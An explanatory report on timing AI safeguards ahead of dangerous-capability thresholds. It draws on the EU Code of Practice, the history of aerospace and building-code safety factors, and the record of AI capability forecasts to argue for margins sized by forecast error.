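# Setting lead times for AI safeguards from forecast error and engineering safety factors

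## What is a safeguard lead time, and why is the forecast date not a safe deadline?

A safeguard lead time is the gap between the date an AI developer plans to have a protective measure working and the later date it expects its models to become dangerous enough to need that measure. The gap matters because many such measures take months to build and forecasts of AI capabilities can be off by months or years. A developer that aims to be ready on the forecast date has no margin if its models become dangerous sooner. Structural and aerospace engineers face a similar problem because they cannot predict loads exactly. They allow for this with a safety factor, the ratio between the load a structure must withstand and the largest load its designers expect in service.

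### Two uncertain dates

Planning starts from a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the safety rules from the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Its examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests, and initially limiting access to vetted users. Developers who sign the code must also protect the model's parameters, the learned numbers that make up the model, against theft.

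The date on which a model crosses a threshold is hard to predict and can remain unclear afterwards. According to the International AI Safety Report (2026), a review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, several companies released models with heightened safeguards in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies could no longer tell whether their models had crossed a threshold. The experts also warn that the way models acquire new capabilities is "often difficult to predict, even for developers", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026).

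The other date is the ready date, when the safeguard works and has passed its tests. The definition includes tests because the EU Code requires a safeguard to withstand people trying to defeat it, for instance by jailbreaking (wording requests so that the model ignores its restrictions) or by further training that removes the restrictions. A filter that engineers have switched on but not tested against such attacks is not yet ready. The ready date is uncertain too, since the work can run late.

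### Lead time on a simple timeline

Build time is the time from starting work on a safeguard to its ready date. The forecast arrival date is forecasters' median estimate of when a model will cross the threshold, corrected for known bias. They think the crossing is equally likely to come before or after that date. Lead time is the forecast arrival date minus the planned ready date.

A hypothetical developer has a forecast arrival date 24 months away and a safeguard that takes 12 months to build. It could start building now or wait a year.

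| Plan (invented numbers) | Work starts | Planned ready date | Forecast arrival date | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at once | Month 0 | Month 12 | Month 24 | 12 months |
| Aim for the forecast date | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 24 | 0 months |

Twelve months is also the longest lead time this developer can plan for, unless it builds faster. Each month it waits shortens that maximum by a month.

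The lead time the developer needs depends on the errors in both dates, and those errors have two parts, bias and residual error. Bias is the average error of past forecasts. Suppose a forecaster's past dates were all too late, half of them by 2 months and half by 18. The average miss is 10 months, so the forecaster can move the next date forward by that much. With the same correction, half of the past dates would still have been 8 months too early and half 8 months too late. This remaining scatter is the residual error, which statisticians express as a standard deviation. The forecaster cannot subtract it because nobody knows beforehand whether the next forecast will be too early or too late. The hypothetical developer has a residual error of 8 months on its arrival date and 4 months on its build time.

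### Late half the time

If the developer aims to finish the safeguard in month 24, the median forecast date, it will be late about half the time, even if the forecast is unbiased and the engineers finish on schedule. This is because there is a 50% chance that the threshold is crossed before the median date, whatever the shape of the forecast errors.

The size of the residual error determines how late the safeguard will be. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 months, a late safeguard is late by a little over six months on average, and in about one case in six the model crosses the threshold more than eight months before the safeguard is ready. The build time is also uncertain. If the work is as likely to finish early as late, by similar amounts, and its delays are unrelated to the pace of AI progress, the chance of being late stays at one half, but the possible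 delays grow longer. If the work tends to overrun, the chance is worse than one half.

The on-time probability is the chance that the safeguard is ready before a model crosses the threshold. It is near 50% with a lead time of zero and rises as the lead time gets longer. A buffer is the part of a lead time that a developer sets aside for one source of error. Some developers state their buffers as a multiple of effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) instead of in months.

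A developer can sometimes prevent harm from a late safeguard by holding the model back until the safeguard is ready. Under the EU Code, signatories may proceed with a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must withhold, restrict or withdraw it as necessary. A late filter on a public service may therefore delay the launch without harming the public. But this option depends on the developer noticing that the model has crossed the threshold and accepting the delay. It also does little against theft, since a thief can copy a model that its developer has never released. The Code's security duties therefore apply throughout the model's life, including development. Protection against theft has to be ready by the time a sufficiently capable model exists, which can be well before launch.

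### What the EU Code already requires

The Code, written by independent experts, is the nearest thing to an existing rule on lead times. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), it was published on 10 July 2025 and is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed there would be about 5 to 15 of them. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

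Each signatory must write a framework, a standing document on how it manages severe risks. Under Measure 4.1 of the chapter, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, the framework generally has to divide each such risk into tiers, which are capability thresholds under another name. Signatories define the tiers by what a model can do, make them measurable, and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. For each risk with tiers, Measure 1.1 requires an outline of the safeguards for each tier and an estimate of when the company reasonably foresees having a model beyond the highest tier that any of its existing models has reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must justify it and state the assumptions and uncertainties behind it.

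A signatory must state which safeguard it will need and roughly when. Measure 1.1 does not require it to estimate how long the safeguard will take to build, and without that estimate nobody can tell from the framework when work should start. The measure allows ranges and distributions but does not require them, so a company could arguably comply by giving a single date and a paragraph on its uncertainties. A reader could not calculate a residual error from that.

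Measure 4.1 also requires a safety margin. When a signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave room for three kinds of uncertainty:

- changes in the source of the risk, such as capability gains after the assessment;
- weaknesses in the assessment, such as tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability, or the historical accuracy of similar assessments;
- safeguards that fail because someone circumvents, disables or subverts them.

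The phrase about historical accuracy is closest to the idea of residual error. A company that recorded its past forecasts and their errors would have the data for both the bias and the scatter. But the link takes some interpretation, because the margin applies to a judgement about how much risk a model poses, and "similar assessments" may refer more to earlier tests of models than to earlier forecasts of dates. The measure requires only that the margin be "appropriate for the systemic risk". It sets no formula, minimum or unit, so a company that wants a margin in months has to do the conversion itself.

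Measure 4.2 addresses timing more directly. Signatories must act when a risk is unacceptable or when they can reasonably foresee that it will "soon" become so. The measure does not specify how many months "soon" means. A sensible reading would tie the word to the build time, because a warning is of little use if it comes after the necessary work should have started.

The chapter requires signatories to look ahead over two fixed periods. At least every 12 months, a signatory must assess whether its framework suits the way it expects to develop and deploy models over the next 12 months. Its report on each model must also outline how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months and which new safeguards it intends for later versions. Both periods are short compared with a long build. If the invented developer noticed the threshold only when it was 12 months away, it would have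 to start building that day and, if on schedule, would finish on the forecast date with no lead time. If it relied on the six-month outlook, it would plan to finish six months after that date. The estimates under Measure 1.1 have no such limit, so they are the better place to look for a distant threshold.

The United States has instead used calendar dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House in December to have an internal team and an external auditor monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Fixed dates are easy to check, but CNA's account doesn't mention that these were based on a forecast of capabilities. Without such a forecast, nobody can tell whether the controls will be early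 or late.

### Who checks the margin

Signatories must detail their safety margins in the report on each model, which goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. They need to publish only summaries, and only "as necessary". The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models on 2 August 2026, and has said it will concentrate on whether companies that have signed the Code adhere to it. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) gives 29 August and reports that one set of requests concerned safety, security, external evaluation and monitoring after release.

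*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) describes a limit of such checks: the AI Office holds companies to definitions that they partly write themselves and that outsiders cannot easily compare. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make the companies' choices visible without dictating them. The same problem applies to the safety margin, because two companies could face the same threshold, choose very different margins, and each defend its choice as appropriate.

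### Pooled forecasts

Measure 1.1 allows companies to draw on aggregate forecasts and joint estimates, and the AI Office has discussed that option with them. The Signatory Taskforce, where the Office and signatories discuss how to apply the Code, held its third meeting in March 2026. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, participants considered how to estimate when AI systems might reach higher and riskier capability levels, including by combining companies' estimates into one industry-wide view.

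Pooling should help when companies err independently, because their mistakes partly cancel, but it helps less when they all extrapolate the same trends and would be wrong together. Measure 1.1 concerns the date on which a company's own models will pass a tier, whereas a pooled date might describe when the first company, or a typical one, will get there. Even if pooling makes the forecast more accurate, its median is still not a safe deadline. If pooling cut the invented residual error from 8 months to 4, a safeguard planned for the forecast date would be late just as often, though by an average of about three months instead of six when it was late.

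No public decision on a pooling method appears to have followed. The taskforce met again on 17 July 2026, and the AI Office published its report on 3 August, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026). CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) lists the topics as monitoring models after release, clauses that let a company relax its standards when competitors deploy unsafe systems, and copyright. Only the monitoring relates to forecasts, and only indirectly, because Measure 3.5 requires signatories to use their best efforts to gather information for their timeline estimates through such monitoring.

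The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, interprets the chapter's rules on who inside a company answers for severe risks and provides a detailed checklist. There does not seem to be a similar public guide for the safety margin, so each developer chooses how large its margin should be and how to derive it.

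## How do structural and aerospace engineers size a safety factor?

In the 1920s, each type of aircraft had its own strength requirement. The US Army Air Corps settled on a single safety factor of 1.5 in the 1930s, and spacecraft engineers later adopted 1.4. Neither number came from a calculation of probabilities. Engineers who write building codes do use such calculations, and their method is more useful for turning a measured forecast error into a lead time.

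### Load and strength

A load is a force that acts on a structure, such as the lift that bends a wing or the weight of snow on a roof. Strength is the largest load the structure can carry without failing. Both vary, since some gusts are stronger than others and pieces of the same metal differ slightly in strength.

Engineers start from the limit load. Larsen and Raju's *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach* defines this for aircraft as the maximum load expected over the lifetime of the entire fleet. Engineers multiply the limit load by the safety factor to get the ultimate load. The structure must carry the limit load without harmful permanent bending and the ultimate load without breaking.

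Suppose the limit load on a wing fitting is 100 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of ten tonnes. With a safety factor of 1.5, the fitting has to survive 150 kilonewtons. If analysis shows that it would break only at 165, aerospace engineers say it has a 10% margin of safety. The phrase has a broader meaning in the EU Code.

The limit load is already conservative. For crewed spacecraft, engineers often simulate the launch many times and choose the load that 99.87% of the simulated launches stay below, which is three standard deviations above the mean on a bell curve. Early in a project they also multiply the calculated loads by an uncertainty factor, usually at least 1.5 in the first round. They reduce this factor as their models improve and can drop it once they have built the structure and verified the model. A forecast arrival date is a median, so it has no such margin built in. A developer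 who applied a safety factor of 1.5 to it could not expect an aircraft's level of protection.

### How aircraft came to use 1.5

*Factor of Safety* (Muller and Schmid, 1978), by two US Air Force engineers, is the fullest history of the aircraft safety factor. It draws mainly on the accounts of two men involved in the original requirements. In the 1920s, designers worked to a load factor, the multiple of an aircraft's weight that its structure had to bear before breaking. They assumed that aircraft would normally meet about half of that load in service, which implied a safety factor of 2.0, but no rule required pilots to stay within that limit.

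Flight tests soon undermined the assumption. In 1924 the pilot James Doolittle pulled up so sharply that the load on his aircraft reached 7.8 times its weight, close to its design load factor of 8.5. The Air Corps raised the design load factor for fighters to 12, and by 1930 a PW-9 fighter had reached a load factor of 9 in tests.

Engineers drew opposite conclusions from the PW-9 tests. The measured loads on the tail were about two-thirds of the design loads. The first team to analyse them assumed a safety factor of 2.0 and concluded that the design loads were too low. A second team assumed a factor of 1.5 and found that the measurements supported it. According to Muller and Schmid, neither value had a statistical basis. If the second team had instead compared the load factor of 9 that the aircraft reached with the 12 it was designed for, it would have arrived at a safety factor of 1.33.

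The Air Corps first required a safety factor of 1.5 in 1930, for tail loads only, and extended it to the whole aircraft in the March 1934 edition of its design handbook. By then aircraft were already flying at two-thirds of their ultimate load without apparent damage, which is the share a factor of 1.5 allows. F. R. Shanley, who worked on the civil rules, preferred a factor of 1.5 over 2.0 because it let pilots use more of the strength their aircraft already had. A. Epstein, who wrote the Air Corps specification of 1936, later said the factor came from an opinion about what was typical of flight in service.

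The Air Corps also had to choose the load that the factor would multiply. It adopted a chart of the speeds and accelerations within which a pilot could fly the aircraft, and based those limits on the load factors then in use. Designing for the highest recorded load would have meant an ultimate load factor of 15.75, which the engineers rejected because of the extra weight. The 1.5 factor was therefore used together with a limit on how pilots flew.

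The factor of 1.5 probably did not come from the properties of the aluminium alloy 17ST, though that explanation is popular. *White Paper on Factors of Safety* (Raju, Stadler and colleagues, 2012) traces the factor to 17ST and states that the alloy broke at 1.5 times the stress that permanently deformed it. But *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft* (Zipay, Modlin and Larsen) reproduces a 1940 table in which the ratio for ordinary 17ST sheet is 1.72. A newer alloy, 24ST, did have a ratio of about 1.5, but the Air Corps had already adopted the factor for tails when it began using that alloy. US law still requires a factor of 1.5 for airliners.

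### Why spacecraft use 1.4

The factor of 1.4 comes from a study for the X-20 Dyna-Soar, a planned American spaceplane. According to Zipay and colleagues, engineers at an Air Force laboratory chose 1.4 for its booster to save weight, paired it with a factor of 1.1 against permanent deformation, and meant the two to be used together. But NASA programmes accepted 1.4 with a factor of 1.0 against deformation. They compensated by controlling the loads, for example with software updates on the day of launch and restrictions on how the vehicle flew during re-entry.

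In the early 1990s NASA asked structural engineers from across the agency to agree on minimum factors, because practice varied between its centres. Their 1996 standard rests on consensus judgement. Engineers from crewed and robotic programmes agreed on 1.4 for metal structures, since a lower value would have saved little weight for the added risk. The current edition, NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022), keeps 1.4, but engineers must define the service environment and limit loads well, and manufacturers must follow standard aerospace controls. The factor of 1.25 set for missiles in 1959 came from a kind of trial and error, according to Muller and Schmid.

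Engineers have long known that the justification for safety factors is weak. *Factors of Safety*, a 1977 report for NATO's aeronautical research group, mentioned the "lack of a rational basis" for the factors used in aircraft. Larsen and Raju remarked in 2015 that much of the report's account still applied.

### What the factor covers

Engineers still disagree about which errors the 1.5 safety factor covers, because nobody derived it from a list of errors. Two documents by NASA engineers give nearly opposite answers.

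| Does the factor cover it? | Zipay and colleagues | Raju and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Loads above the limit load | Yes | No |
| Deflections beyond those at limit load | Yes | Not listed |
| Parts thinner than assumed but within tolerance | Yes | Not listed |
| Inaccurate structural analysis | No | Yes |
| Scatter in material strength | No | Yes, unless it is large |
| Manufacturing errors | No | Only normal variation in workmanship |
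| Poor design | No | Not if engineers misunderstood how the part could fail |

Zipay and colleagues have in mind events like the 1966 breakup of a BOAC Boeing 707 over Japan in a gust far above its design limit. Sometimes the extra strength is enough, as in 1985, when a China Airlines 747SP fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes, with accelerations of up to 5 g, and the captain recovered control. Their list also includes thin parts. A spacecraft has tens of thousands of parts, so analysts assume a standard thickness for each, and some acceptable parts turn out thinner. Quality inspectors are responsible for catching misdrilled holes and missing components, and the factor would save a vehicle with such a defect only by luck.

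The legal wording supports Zipay and colleagues because it applies the factor to external loads, but some historical evidence supports Raju and colleagues. In 1939, five years after the general rule, a senior Air Corps engineer considered lowering the factor but dropped the idea after hearing that the factor also covered metal fatigue, inaccurate stress analysis and variations in thickness. Zipay and colleagues partly reject these reasons for the factor.

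The disagreement matters because one team may rely on an allowance to cover unexpected gusts while another relies on it to cover a rough structural model, and together they may use more than there is. Raju and colleagues found a version of this mistake when they audited NASA projects. Some projects had justified factors below 1.4 by saying that their loads were well known, but that was already a condition for lowering the factor from 1.5 to 1.4. A developer can avoid the problem by writing down which error each buffer covers when setting it.

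### Larger factors for untested parts

For launch vehicles and crewed spacecraft, engineers normally build a separate copy of a structure and load it to the ultimate load. They cannot always test every part this way, so some began designing untested parts with a factor of 2.0. Zipay and colleagues trace this habit partly to the early Space Shuttle programme, where engineers accepted 2.0 for modifications to Air Force payloads that had already passed a full test. The rules for the International Space Station also allowed 2.0 for some untested structures, and the factor gradually became an unwritten rule for untested parts in general. Skylab's untested launch shroud had a higher factor of 3.0, and NASA's Goddard centre recommends 2.6.

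Zipay and colleagues call it unacceptable to use the 2.0 factor as a reason not to test. Raju and colleagues recommend higher factors whenever engineers rely on analysis alone, and want NASA to publish specific values. NASA's current standard reflects both views. For metal parts, projects without tests generally need a larger factor, but the larger factor alone does not justify skipping the test. The project also needs a reason to trust its analysis, such as a simple structure with well-known loads or a close resemblance to one that has passed a test. The standard does give specific values for unpressurised glass in robotic missions, 3.0 with a proof test and 5.0 without one.

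Zipay and colleagues have the better argument when the danger is a mistake in the analysis rather than scatter. If an analyst has misunderstood which part carries the load, the real stress may be several times the calculated one. Doubling the safety factor may not help then, but a test could expose the mistake. Extra lead time likewise does not make an untested safeguard work.

### What a lower factor saves

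Lowering the safety factor from 1.5 to 1.4 saves only about 4% of the structural weight. This estimate follows from a study that Zipay and colleagues use, in which the weight of aluminium aircraft built between 1930 and 1950 was proportional to the factor raised to the power 0.604.

They also use a deliberately simple model to show how the safety factor affects risk. It assumes that loads follow a bell curve centred on zero, as they might if gusts pushed up and down equally, and that every structure breaks at exactly its ultimate load. If the limit load is three standard deviations from zero, a factor of 1.5 puts the breaking point at 4.5 standard deviations and a factor of 1.4 puts it at 4.2. The probabilities in the table follow from these assumptions.

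| Safety factor | Structural weight saved compared with 1.5 | Chance that a load exceeds the strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | none | 3 in a million |
| 1.4 | 4% | 13 in a million |
| 1.25 | 10.5% | 88 in a million |

On these figures, saving 4% of the weight makes failure about four times as likely. The absolute probabilities mean little, because real structures vary in strength and many loads do not centre on zero, but the steep rise is informative. A small cut in the safety factor lowers the breaking point to a load that occurs more often.

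Modlin and Zipay (2014), in *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft*, advise engineers to refuse a programme manager's request for a lower factor because there are better ways to save weight, such as tightening manufacturing tolerances or looking for needless caution in the load calculations. Excess caution is expensive because it adds weight. NASA budgeted $10,000 for each pound it removed from the Apollo design and $50,000 for each pound it removed from the Shuttle.

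NASA went below 1.4 for the Shuttle's external fuel tank. Its engineers applied a factor of 1.25 to steady, highly predictable loads, such as weight and constant thrust, and 1.4 to the rest. They averaged the two factors, weighted by each group's share of the total load. If 75% of the load was steady, the result was 0.75 × 1.25 + 0.25 × 1.4, or about 1.29. If less than 75% was steady, they had to use the full 1.4. According to Larsen and Raju, this method helped remove about 6,000 pounds from the tank.

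### A-basis and B-basis strengths

Engineers usually account for scatter in material strength before they apply the safety factor. They break samples and then use a deliberately low strength in their calculations. At least 99% of pieces should exceed the A-basis strength, and at least 90% should exceed the B-basis strength, both with 95% confidence. Engineers use the A-basis where a single part carries the load and the B-basis where the rest of the structure could carry it if the part failed.

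With unlimited test data, the B-basis strength would lie 1.28 standard deviations below the mean, because 90% of a bell curve lies above that point. A small sample gives only rough estimates of the mean and the standard deviation, and by luck it can make a material look stronger and more uniform than it is. Engineers therefore subtract a larger multiple of the standard deviation, called the tolerance factor. Irvine, in *k factor for one-sided normal tolerance limit*, gives the formula:

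k = t / √n

Here n is the number of samples, and t is the 95th percentile of a non-central t-distribution, which accounts for both the mean and the standard deviation being estimates. For the B-basis, the distribution has n − 1 degrees of freedom and a non-centrality parameter of 1.28 × √n.

Take an invented alloy whose samples have a mean strength of 500 megapascals and a standard deviation of 20, whatever the number of samples.

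| Samples | Tolerance factor for B-basis | B-basis strength (invented alloy) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.16 | 377 |
| 5 | 3.41 | 432 |
| 10 | 2.36 | 453 |
| 100 | 1.53 | 469 |
| Unlimited | 1.28 | 474 |

The *Reliability & Life Testing Handbook, Volume 1* lists the values for three and five samples, and Irvine's formula gives those for 10 and 100. With three samples, engineers assume a strength one-fifth lower than they could with unlimited data. The reduction is larger for the A-basis, where the factor for three samples is 10.55.

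This part of the engineers' method also works well for forecasting. A forecaster with five past forecasts can estimate the residual error only roughly, and the true scatter may be much wider than the scatter in those five. The tolerance factor quantifies that uncertainty, provided that the errors roughly follow a bell curve and the next forecast resembles the earlier ones.

### Partial factors in building codes

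A single safety factor applies the same margin to well-known and poorly known loads. Building codes have largely replaced it with partial factors, separate multipliers for each kind of load and for the strength. This approach grew out of the Soviet engineer N. S. Streletzki's research on limit states, the conditions beyond which a structure no longer performs as required. American engineers call the approach load and resistance factor design.

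Missouri S&T's *Allowable Stresses and Loads* gives the basic rule:

γ_D × dead load + γ_L × live load < φ × strength

The dead load is the weight of the structure, and the live load is what the structure has to hold, such as people and furniture. The load factors γ are normally 1 or more, and the resistance factor φ is normally 1 or less. In one of the standard American combinations, engineers multiply the dead load by 1.2 and the live load by 1.6, because they know a building's own weight better than how people will use it. They multiply the strength of a steel beam by 0.90 and the strength of a steel part that could tear apart under tension by 0.75.

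Suppose a beam carries a dead load of 150 kilonewtons and a live load of 50. The factored load is 1.2 × 150 + 1.6 × 50 = 260, and dividing by 0.90 gives a required strength of 289. This is 1.44 times the actual load of 200. If the live load is 150 and the dead load only 50, the required strength rises to 333, or 1.67 times the same total. The beam with the less predictable load needs more strength. (Codes also use smaller multipliers for some loads that seldom peak together, which bears on whether to add separate buffers in full.)

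Lead times also combine better-known and less-known quantities. The hypothetical developer can predict its build time more accurately than its arrival date, and using one multiplier for both would hide that difference.

### The reliability index

Engineers chose the partial factors with the help of the reliability index, β. It measures how far a structure is from failure, in standard deviations. Larsen and Raju give a version for loads and strengths that follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve:

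β = ln(mean strength / mean load) / √(V_R² + V_S²)

V_R is the relative scatter of the strength, and V_S is the relative scatter of the load. Each is a standard deviation divided by its mean, so 0.10 means 10% scatter.

A structure fails when the ratio of its strength to its load drops below 1, so that the logarithm of the ratio is negative. For moderate scatter, that logarithm has a mean of about ln(mean strength / mean load) and a standard deviation of about √(V_R² + V_S²), where V_R and V_S are the coefficients of variation of strength and load. The mean divided by the standard deviation is β, the number of standard deviations between the expected state and failure. With β = 3, the chance of failure is about 1 in 740 over the period for which the load is defined.

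Engineers can turn the formula round to find the factor they need:

factor = exp(β√(V_R² + V_S²))

With β = 3, a strength scatter of 0.05 and a load scatter of 0.10 give a factor of about 1.40. If both scatters double, to 0.10 and 0.20, the factor rises to about 1.96. The larger scatter affects the factor more because the formula squares both. Halving the strength scatter from 0.05 to 0.025 lowers the factor from 1.40 to about 1.36, while halving the load scatter from 0.10 to 0.05 lowers it to about 1.24. If the same holds for dates, a developer gains more by improving the worse of its two estimates.

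The formula's 1.40 and NASA's 1.4 measure different things, so the match does not confirm NASA's factor. The formula gives the ratio of mean strength to mean load. NASA's factor is the ratio of the ultimate load to a limit load that is already well above the mean, and engineers check the ultimate load against a strength that is already below the mean.

In an invented example, the mean load is 100 with a standard deviation of 10, so a limit load three standard deviations above the mean is 130. The mean strength is 140 with a standard deviation of 7, which puts the B-basis strength at about 131 if test data are plentiful. The formula's factor for this structure is 1.40, but the aerospace factor is only 131 / 130, or about 1.01. A structure with an aerospace factor of 1.4 and the same relative scatters would have a β of nearly 6.

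A β of 6 would imply about one failure in a billion, but nobody should take that figure literally. The calculation accounts for scatter in loads and strengths but leaves out the blunders in analysis, design and manufacturing that no safety factor reliably covers. It also depends on the extremes of the distributions, where engineers have little data.

Even this method relies on experience. The engineers who wrote the American steel code looked at the reliability of designs already in use that they considered safe and economical, and chose a β of 3.0 for structural members and 4.5 for the connectors between them. The research took seven years and needed a stock of proven designs, which AI developers do not yet have.

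The target also depends on how much harm a failure would do. For structures that pose little risk to life and do not fail suddenly, American building standards accept a yearly failure probability of about 1 in 8,000, or a β of 2.5 over 50 years. For essential facilities, and for structures whose failure could seriously endanger the community, they accept 1 in 10 million, or a β of 4.5. NASA had set no comparable target for structural failure when Larsen and Raju wrote. The formula requires a target before it can give a factor, and a developer calculating a lead time must likewise start by choosing an on-time probability.

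## How far off have forecasts of AI capabilities been, and what error is left after correction?

Forecasts of AI capabilities have missed by anything from a few months to more than five years. In most recorded misses, models reached a level sooner than forecasters expected, but in some they reached it later. The record is too short and mixed to estimate the error left after correction for any dangerous capability. A developer has to calculate that error from its own past forecasts, and can easily underestimate it.

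### Dangerous capabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most of them did not expect this until after 2030, and the abstract of the full paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, also puts the median date after 2030. But OpenAI's model o3 had reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey. The end of 2030 is 68 months after April 2025, so the median forecast was at least 68 months too late.

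The same experts' median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. Safeguards timed by their forecast would have come more than five years after this fivefold rise in risk.

A later survey had the opposite result. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the outcome of a trial by the non-profit Active Site. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use AI models from mid-2025, some with biological safeguards removed. The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with AI to complete all three core tasks, but only 5.2% did. In the internet-only group 6.6% succeeded, and the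 difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Superforecasters came closest, with a median of 16% for the AI group, and virologists did worst, with 40%. After seeing the results, forecasters expected a success rate of only 11% if someone repeated the trial in 2030, so they now thought the 27% they had predicted for 2025 was more than four years away.

Both surveys concern biology and the models of 2025, but their forecasts erred in opposite directions, probably because it is easier for a model to answer questions about laboratory work than to help a novice complete it. A developer following these forecasts would have built its safeguards years too late if it had defined its capability threshold by the virology test, and early if it had defined it by the success of novices. Correcting a forecast for one kind of threshold by the bias measured on another may therefore make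 it worse.

The forecasts of AI hacking ability come from a survey by the website AI Digest, in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports the results. On Cybench, a set of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions, the best score at the time of the survey was 35%. The median forecast for the end of the year was 62%, and the actual score was 82%. Epoch AI suspects that some respondents did not extrapolate the existing trend and that others expected developers to avoid reporting high scores.

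The median respondent also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high. Respondents gave 60% for a higher cybersecurity rating and 65% for a higher model autonomy rating. OpenAI raised all three. These probabilities can't be converted into an error in months, and they partly concern a company's decision rather than a model's ability. Epoch AI takes the higher biological rating as a sign that models can now give non-experts meaningful help. That fits poorly with the laboratory trial, though the trial used older models.

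### General benchmarks

Forecasters have also underestimated progress on tests of general ability. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. Its report *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that could be scored by 2025. In July 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The participants were too optimistic about carbon capture and green hydrogen, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not clearly beat the algorithm either.

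The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel, which it asked in late 2025 to forecast the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed on 20 December 2025.

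This looks like an error of about five years, but the hard set had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while the experts' forecast of 14% for 2026 corresponds to about two. A model that solves 20% of such problems on average would still solve five or more out of 15 about one time in six, so some of the apparent forecast error may be luck.

In April and May 2026, a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public forecast the 80% task horizon published by METR, a research non-profit. This is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median forecasts for the end of 2026 as 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The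 longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which passed the public's forecast almost eight months early. The experts' forecast cannot be scored until the year ends. A blogger who forecast METR's 50% horizon in mid-January thought by early March that the forecast was clearly too low (*Hurtling through 2026*, 2026).

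Some forecasts were close. The AI Digest respondents expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the result was 40.7%. They expected 1.1 on RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research, and the result was 1.13. Both forecasts covered only a year, and errors tend to grow over longer periods.

### Forecasts that were too fast

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described AI advancing to superintelligence during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a milestone that the scenario placed 12 months after publication would come about 18.5 months after publication.

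Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, a test on real software problems, were clearly too high. The scenario had models scoring 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%. The AI Digest respondents' median forecast for the end of the year was 88%, and the actual score was 80.9%. Their forecast was even higher than the 87% of problems solved by at least one of the models Epoch AI had run on the test.

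The group later raised its estimate of progress to 70–90% of the scenario's pace (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026), so the same 12-month milestone would be one to five months late. Part of the increase may come from a change in what was graded, because the graders had dropped some old predictions since the earlier estimate, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025.

*AI 2027* was also not a median forecast. Its pace implied that an AI would outperform the best human programmers by March 2027, but co-author Eli Lifland's own median for that milestone was 2030. A developer needs to score its forecasters' median dates, because if it scores a fast scenario instead, it will mistake the gap between the scenario and the median for bias.

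Individuals have made bolder predictions that failed. *2025 in AI predictions* lists one person who gave a 60% chance that in 2025 an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, but none did.

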